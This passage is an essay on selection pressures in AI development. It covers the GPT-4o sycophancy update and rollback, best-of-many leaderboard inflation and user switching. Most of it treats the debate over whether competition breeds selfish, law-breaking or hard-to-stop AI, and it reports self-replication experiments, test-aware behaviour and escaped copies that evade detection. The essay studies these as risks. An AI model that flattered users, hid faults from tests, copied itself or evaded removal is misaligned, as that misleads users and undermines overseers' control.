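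OpenAI had a problem with those buttons in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

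By that account, OpenAI usually tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one candidate. The April candidate changed memory, data freshness and feedback use, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

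A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, while users' ratings score it two points above. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on ratings, the flattering answer trails by 0.4 points. If a change moves 10% of the total weight from the main signal to others that favour flattery as much as ratings do, it still trails by 0.1. A second change of the same size puts it 0.2 ahead. With a selection strength of 1 and equal shares at the start, the same Boltzmann selection rule would reduce flattering answers to 40% under the original weights but raise them to 55% after both changes.

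OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

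*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the candidate won. It reports that engineers created many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of those few, the standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going.

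If this is right, OpenAI applied truncation to the test scores and then copied the surviving version with the highest user approval. In its account, OpenAI lists preferences and "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but does not say that daily return decided this launch. A few months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that the company does not measure success by time spent, but pays attention to whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly. This is consistent with the employees' description but does not confirm it.

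The two accounts differ more clearly on the version that OpenAI restored. The company described it as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that this version, called GG, was sycophantic too, and quoted a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the last couple of" updates. They wrote that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sycophancy thus survived as a correlated trait, because it came in the same version as those gains. A company that chooses between whole versions can't combine the coding skill of one with the candour of another without training a new version.

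Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so most of the article concerns other versions. The cases also don't establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

A gentler selection rule would probably not have prevented the April update. The new training signal and the A/B test both rewarded what users liked at the time, so the test was poorly suited to exposing a fault in the signal. Even if OpenAI had given each finalist users in proportion to its approval, HH would have received the most. The controlled studies of audience approval described earlier also support this conclusion. However, neither account gives the finalists' scores, so outsiders cannot tell by how much HH won or which version would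 have won on another measure.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. After they protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the reversal came within 24 hours.

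The pressure to win users back continued in October, when the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said it had previously brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to change how they worked and preferred its warmth. OpenAI said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a "Friendly" tone and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

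Fortune (2026) reported a second revolt and estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers instead to the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention, the figure would be 800,000. Either way, the percentage is a poor measure of how many people preferred the old model, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and only paying users, a minority, could choose it.

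OpenAI's explanation resembles truncation with a cut-off on usage. Pure truncation would have eliminated GPT-4o's warmth along with the model, unless other versions already had it, but OpenAI built some of that warmth into the successors before it removed the original. A small group's complaints therefore had far more influence than the group's share of usage would have given them under proportional selection.

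Removal was also less final than extinction is in the mathematical models, where a lost strategy returns only if someone invents it again. OpenAI restored GG within a day or so and GPT-4o about as quickly, because it still had both. According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the retired models would stay available to outside developers through OpenAI's API. According to the same page, GPT-5.1, one of the models the protests had shaped, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

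### Leaderboards and the luckiest score

Developers also compete on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, for years the best known, visitors compare two answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests and 243 models, and found that a few companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

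To test how much a second attempt can help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, a rating's random error has a standard deviation of about 11 points. Two identical models would then differ by at least 17 points about 27% of the time, so chance alone could explain the gap.

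The same figure shows how much a developer can gain by keeping only the best result. Every rating lies above or below the model's true level by chance, and the highest of several ratings is usually one that chance has raised. For N identical variants,

expected best rating = true rating + 11 × m

where m is the average of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

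| Identical variants tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.00 |
| Expected inflation, in points | 0 | 6 | 9 | 17 | 22 |

With 27 attempts, a developer could therefore expect to publish a rating 22 points too high without improving anything. Rating just the winner again on a new set of votes would remove the inflation, because its earlier luck would not carry over.

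Real variants differ in quality. If the true ratings of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best published rating would be about 46 points above the variants' average true rating. About 35 of those points would reflect a real advantage in the Arena, and 11 would be luck. Picking the best of many variants is thus a fairly effective way to find one that Arena visitors like. It also rewards developers whose variants differ widely, just as a strict cut-off favours agents with variable scores.

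Singh and colleagues report larger gains from simulations, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures are hard to reconcile, and both come from simulated variants that differ in quality, so neither measures luck alone. In a second live test, the group submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them.

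A real advantage in the Arena may not carry over to other uses. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Companies that test more variants also collect more of this data.

The Arena's organisers also select among models, and had cut 205 of the 243 to almost no contests without notice, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were models whose weights anyone can download. Several members of the research group disclose that they work at Cohere, a company whose models compete in the Arena. The group recommends that the organisers publish every score and limit each company to a few private variants at a time, for instance three. For identical models, a limit of three would reduce the expected inflation from 22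 points to 9.

### Customers who change models

Users also select models by switching between them. Some of this switching is visible on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models through a single connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the most used model there usually keeps its lead for only a few months. The ten leading models in December 2025 had held 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier.

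Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed more recent OpenRouter records, up to April 2026. The average account had used more than five models, and 70% had used at least two providers. The share of tokens from requests in which a model calls an external tool, the usual sign of an agent, had grown from almost nothing in 2024 to about half. However, OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's usage, and developers are probably overrepresented among its customers.

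A firm that has tried five models may still do most of its work with one. Demirer and colleagues found that in any given month about half of firms used a single model, and most of the others put more than 90% of their usage on one. They conclude that firms are mostly experimenting.

Some of this switching is imitation. Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through online technology forums (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). DeepSeek's users rated word of mouth as their strongest reason for adopting it, at 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.00 each for its interface and speed. OpenRouter also publishes usage rankings of models, and Demirer and colleagues call these rankings influential.

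Under the pairwise imitation rule, an agent sees how well another has scored. Recommendations and usage rankings work somewhat differently. A friend's recommendation may reflect results or only enthusiasm. A usage ranking shows popularity, so following it is closer to conformist copying, which can keep a model in the lead whatever its quality. OpenRouter could measure this effect by hiding the ranking from a random group of customers and comparing their choices with those of other customers.

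A model may lose market share because users found a better one, because a rival cut its price or because its developer released a successor, and market share data alone don't show which. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took usage from older Sonnet models and left other companies' models largely unaffected. On a chart, this would look like one model beating another, although the customers had moved to the next version of the same product. Promotions can also change usage. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, links a sudden change in how people used xAI's models to a period when some consumer apps offered them free.

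### What weakens selection by performance

Many customers stay with a model for reasons that have little to do with how it compares with its rivals. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started elsewhere rated it 2.82. Habit could explain the gap, but so could taste, since people who began with a rival may have wanted something that ChatGPT does not offer. The second group also had only 39 people. When the researchers asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a hypothetical 25% price rise, 43.5% said they would keep their plan and 20.3% said they would switch to a competitor.

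Firms also face costs when they rebuild their software around a new model. *State of AI* reports that most groups of new users on OpenRouter quickly drifted away, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month. The study suggests that these models were the first to solve a problem for their users, who then built systems around the models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared 16 families of models with downloadable weights and found that five received 87.4% of requests and that old versions remained in use alongside new ones. Existing integrations probably explain part of this, but an old version may still be the best one for a particular job, and a snapshot of demand cannot distinguish between these explanations.

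A rough calculation suggests that inertia can slow the spread of a better model from months to years. Suppose the better model starts with 10% of users, and each month every user compares models with one other user chosen at random. If 73% of those who meet a user of the other model choose the better one for the following month, it reaches half of the users in about five months. If only a tenth of users make a comparison in any month, it takes about four years. Inertia doesn't change the direction of selection in this example, but when leading models change every few months, a successor would replace the better model long before it had spread.

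Bundling models with cloud services limits which models a customer compares. During the period Demirer and colleagues studied, Amazon's and Google's cloud services offered Anthropic's models and Microsoft's offered OpenAI's. A firm that already kept its data with one of these services could more easily adopt the models sold there, even if a model sold elsewhere did better in tests. Microsoft has since added Anthropic's models, which widens the range its customers can compare without any change in the models themselves.

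Safety reviews can remove a candidate however well it performs. Meta required versions to pass both automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, before public release. Such a review applies a fixed cut-off to a separate score, so its effect depends on what that score covers. OpenAI's safety checks in April 2025 focused mainly on harm that malicious users might do with the model, and the sycophantic update passed them. After the rollback, OpenAI promised that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could also block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

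## The dispute over who does the selecting

The companies in the previous section chose which versions to keep, but they considered customers and rivals when choosing. Writers who apply evolutionary theory to AI disagree about whether people or competition do the selecting in such cases. If people do, AI agents may develop whatever traits people want, as dogs did under breeders, whereas competition may favor whatever traits help the agents spread, as it does in wild animals.

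### Competition as the selector

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the best-known case that competition does the selecting. His premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. An agent is selfish, by his definition, if its behaviour helps its own information spread at the expense of others, whatever it intends. An AI companion so charming that its users protest against its removal would count.

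Hendrycks's main example is the limits firms place on their agents. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm tells its agent not to get caught. The less restricted agent has all the other's options and some extra ones. If it uses them well, it performs better, its owner gains an advantage over competitors, and other firms copy it. Hendrycks expects a similar advantage for agents that are hard to switch off and for agents that only appear useful.

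Evolution has also produced altruism, but Hendrycks doubts that the causes of altruism in nature would protect people. Agents have a reason to return favours only while people have something to offer them. Kin selection and group selection would make AI agents favour one another.

Developers could refuse to copy selfish agents, but Hendrycks replies that a developer who does so may end up with a less competitive product while somebody else builds the selfish one. On this view, competition mostly determines what people select, and nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

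### AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution. Dog breeding meets them too and has often produced the opposite of selfishness, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover every kind of selection, but the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses the criteria.

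Boudry and Friederich borrow a test from biology, in which domestication depends on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems count as domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous.

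They claim that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, so selfishness is not the default. They do not claim that domesticated AI is safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers borrow freely from one another, because the lines of descent become tangled. This argument is less convincing for individual behaviours. In Schlag's model, people copy strangers rather than inheriting behaviour from parents, but the population still follows the replicator equation. Borrowing makes it harder to tell which system descends from which, but it can spread a successful behaviour faster than descent alone.

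### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning, *Evolvable AI*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. This distinction closely matches the one between domesticated and feral AI, but the three are more worried about both kinds of scenario.

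The researchers worry about breeding AI because developers select it for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape control. Farmers, by contrast, bred animals for traits that did not affect the farmers' ability to control them, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The researchers recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under "absolute and complete" central human control.

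Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that greater ability does not bring a wish to dominate. His example was chess programs, which have long outplayed every human without becoming harder to control. The example does not test the worry very well, because a chess program can act only on the board. An agent that writes code and uses online accounts has far more ways to use its ability against its operators. The essay also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and a shorter version became a letter to the journal titled "Domesticated, not feral".

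In July the journal printed *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that the principle ignores the benefits people lose when they delay a technology, citing opposition to nuclear energy and genetically modified crops as examples. Both sides nevertheless support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how near the danger is and how much protection selective breeding by humans offers in the meantime.

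### Who controls copying

The journal paper objects that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if a developer selects for docility, users, platforms and criminals may later select for other traits. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, since countless medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, often unconsciously. Boudry also expects varied preferences to make it less likely that all AI systems evolve in the same direction.

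AI still fits the definition of domestication under that reply, but the definition becomes much less reassuring. If thousands of people each choose an agent for their own reasons, nobody has chosen the overall result. Varied preferences prevent convergence only on traits that some selectors favour and others reject. An agent that exaggerates its success could appeal to a hobbyist, a bank and a fraudster alike. Researchers could look for such traits by following modified copies of one public model in several communities. If the same unwanted behaviour became more common in every community, that would support Müller and colleagues, whereas copies that diverged according to their users' stated aims would support Boudry.

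Self-copying is a more direct threat to human control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and in which models exploited security flaws to copy themselves to other machines. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. An ecosystem scenario would also need copies that differ, pass on their differences and survive at different rates as a result. Several generations of unauthorised copies that changed in this way would be strong evidence for their view. It would count against their view if escaped copies repeatedly failed to persist even when nobody tried to find and remove them.

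Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to the journal, turn this into an audit. They would check whether a system can create new instances, generate variants, and pass on prompts, memories or code. They would also check what selects among the variants and what access the system has to browsers, cloud computing and other outside resources. By these criteria, a system can move gradually from breeding towards an ecosystem. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own coding agents, generates and passes on its own variants, but people set the coding tests that decide which agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues regard it as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry calls it breeding because people set the tests.

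If agents did escape, attempts to remove them would favour those that were hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues conclude that any imperfect control will undermine itself. Strong control does give an undetectable agent a larger advantage, but it can still work without being perfect because it leaves far fewer chances for such an agent to arise. Suppose 1,000 escaped agents are each replaced by ten copies per round, and one copy in a million happens to be undetectable. If defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies, the population shrinks tenfold each round and makes only about 11,000 copies before it dies out, so the chance that an undetectable one ever appears is about 1%. If defenders delete only half, the agents make more than a million copies within four rounds, and an undetectable one probably appears.

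Boudry expects a long contest between feral AI and defenders, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. That is a reason to doubt human extinction, but the contest would still be a lasting problem.

AI systems might also take over the breeding. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers a future in which an AI's traits depend on how well earlier AIs designed and spread their descendants. Boudry and Friederich argue that such evolution would not be blind, because the AI systems would plan it. But planned selection need not serve people, since the AI systems would set the criteria.

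### Whether competition leaves a free choice

Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite commercial and national rivalry. In aviation, competition rewarded safety because passengers wanted safe flights, regulators set standards, and a security failure could ruin an airline. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque.

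The comparison with airlines shows that competition need not erode safety, but this depends on failures being public and harming the buyers, as plane crashes do. Some AI behaviour harms people other than the buyer, as when a pricing agent overcharges its owner's customers, and some, such as flattery, pleases the buyer. Competition gives developers much less reason to remove either kind of behaviour.

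The GPT-4o case fits both accounts, since OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update but later restored the model under pressure from customers. Hendrycks can describe any commercial decision as natural selection, and Boudry can describe any decision by a person as breeding. Telling the accounts apart requires cases where a developer loses customers by releasing a safer version. If developers usually keep the safer version for a year or more, they can really choose the selection criteria. If they usually bring the old behaviour back, Hendrycks is right about the pressure.

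One developer's restraint may still not determine what most agents do. Suppose two developers each have half of the users, and one removes a popular but harmful behaviour while its rival keeps it. If the first developer's number of users then falls by 2% a month relative to the rival's, it will have about a third of the market after three years. The harmful behaviour spreads even though the first developer freely chose to remove it. Hendrycks's argument is therefore stronger for the whole population of agents than for any single company. Regulation that binds both developers would remove the rival's advantage.

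### Whether breeders see what they select

Müller and colleagues argue that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing any genetics. That is true, but their ignorance sometimes led to harm. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that potato breeding has often produced poisonous plants by reactivating a dormant gene.

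Rare failures are hard to find by watching behaviour. If an agent fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the fault about 90% of the time. Testers need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A system that can recognise a test may also behave well only during tests.

Boudry and Friederich find this last possibility circular as an explanation of selfishness, because an AI system would hide selfish aims from its selectors only if it already had some. For Darwinian selection to produce those aims, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The objection works against accounts that begin with a scheming system, but it does not apply to changes in a correlated trait. In the arithmetic market that charged for tokens, for example, accuracy fell although nobody wanted wrong answers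 or tried to hide them.

Boudry also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, arguing that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is true only if developers do not learn from deployment. Cursor trains on its users' reactions, and in Williams and colleagues' experiment, training on ratings was enough to make false claims of success more common. Successful deception can spread this way even if the model has no interest in the outcome.

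Developers could settle part of this disagreement by measuring, across many versions, behaviours that they never score or train on. If harmful behaviours stayed rare, that would be evidence that developers, like breeders, control more than the traits they look at. If they became more common while official test results improved, Müller and colleagues would have the better case. Boudry cites a report that newer models score better on alignment tests, but this is weaker evidence if developers also use those tests to decide what to release.

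### Danger without selfishness

Ramsey and Tao (2026) argue that selfishness is not the source of the danger. The experiments described earlier give this view some support, because their harmful outcomes did not require agents that cared about their own survival. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry that people should not expect AI to want to dominate humanity, because developers select it for usefulness. But a system that is useful to its owner can still harm others.

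*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists selection pressures among seven risk factors that can lead groups of AI agents into conflict, harmful collusion or failures of coordination, and it avoids the question of selfishness. This approach fits the evidence better than arguing over whether selection is natural or artificial, because it focuses on the behaviour that a given arrangement rewards.

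Blind selection does not always favour selfishness either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how behaviour that benefits people can spread because it protects AI lineages against shared risks. Suppose self-directed copies multiply by four in a good year and all disappear in a bad one, while aligned copies hold steady in both. A lineage that splits its copies evenly between the two behaviours each year multiplies by 2.5 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones. If the two kinds of year are equally common, this lineage grows by about 12% a year in the long run, even though half its copies are self-directed. A purely aligned lineage does not grow, and a purely self-directed one dies out in the first bad year.

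### What control of copying leaves open

Both sides treat human control of reproduction as the main safeguard. That control lets people stop copying an agent, but it does not determine which norms spread while copying continues. A breeder still has to use scores to decide which candidates survive, and the result can depend on the level of selection, as with hens, or on the selection rule, as in the hawk-dove game.

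Hendrycks's example of an agent that breaks the law when it can get away with it shows how much the selection rule matters. Suppose rule-breaking agents always score 11 and law-abiding ones always score 10. Each round, inspectors catch and remove some of the rule-breakers, and the developer then applies a selection rule to the remaining agents. Under truncation, the number of places is a fixed share of the original population. The table shows how many rule-breakers the inspectors must catch for law-abiding agents to increase their share of the population.

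| Selection rule | Rule-breakers that inspectors must catch each round |
|---|---|
| Keep every agent that scores at least 9.5 | Any |
| Proportional selection | More than 9% |
| Remove the bottom tenth | More than 10% |
| Keep the top half | More than 50% |
| Keep the top tenth | More than 90% |
| Copy only the best | All |

If inspectors catch 20% of rule-breaking agents each round, proportional selection reduces the rule-breakers' share from 50% to 44% in two rounds, while keeping only the top-scoring half raises it to 100%. In both cases, people control all the copying, the scores are the same, and nobody wants agents that break the law. Keeping the top half favours rule-breakers because a one-point lead is enough to determine which agents are kept, so only very good inspection can offset their advantage.

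The ranking of the rules depends on the size of the rule-breakers' lead. If rule-breakers scored 20, inspectors would have to catch more than half of them under proportional selection as well, while the figures for truncation would not change. A developer who cannot inspect agents well could therefore set a fixed standard that law-abiding agents can meet and give no credit for exceeding it. This would slow progress in whatever the score measures.

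Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that cover prompts, memories, tools and modified models. These records would show which agents descended from which, but to explain why a behaviour spread, developers would also need to record the scores of the agents they dropped and the rule they used to choose which agents to keep.
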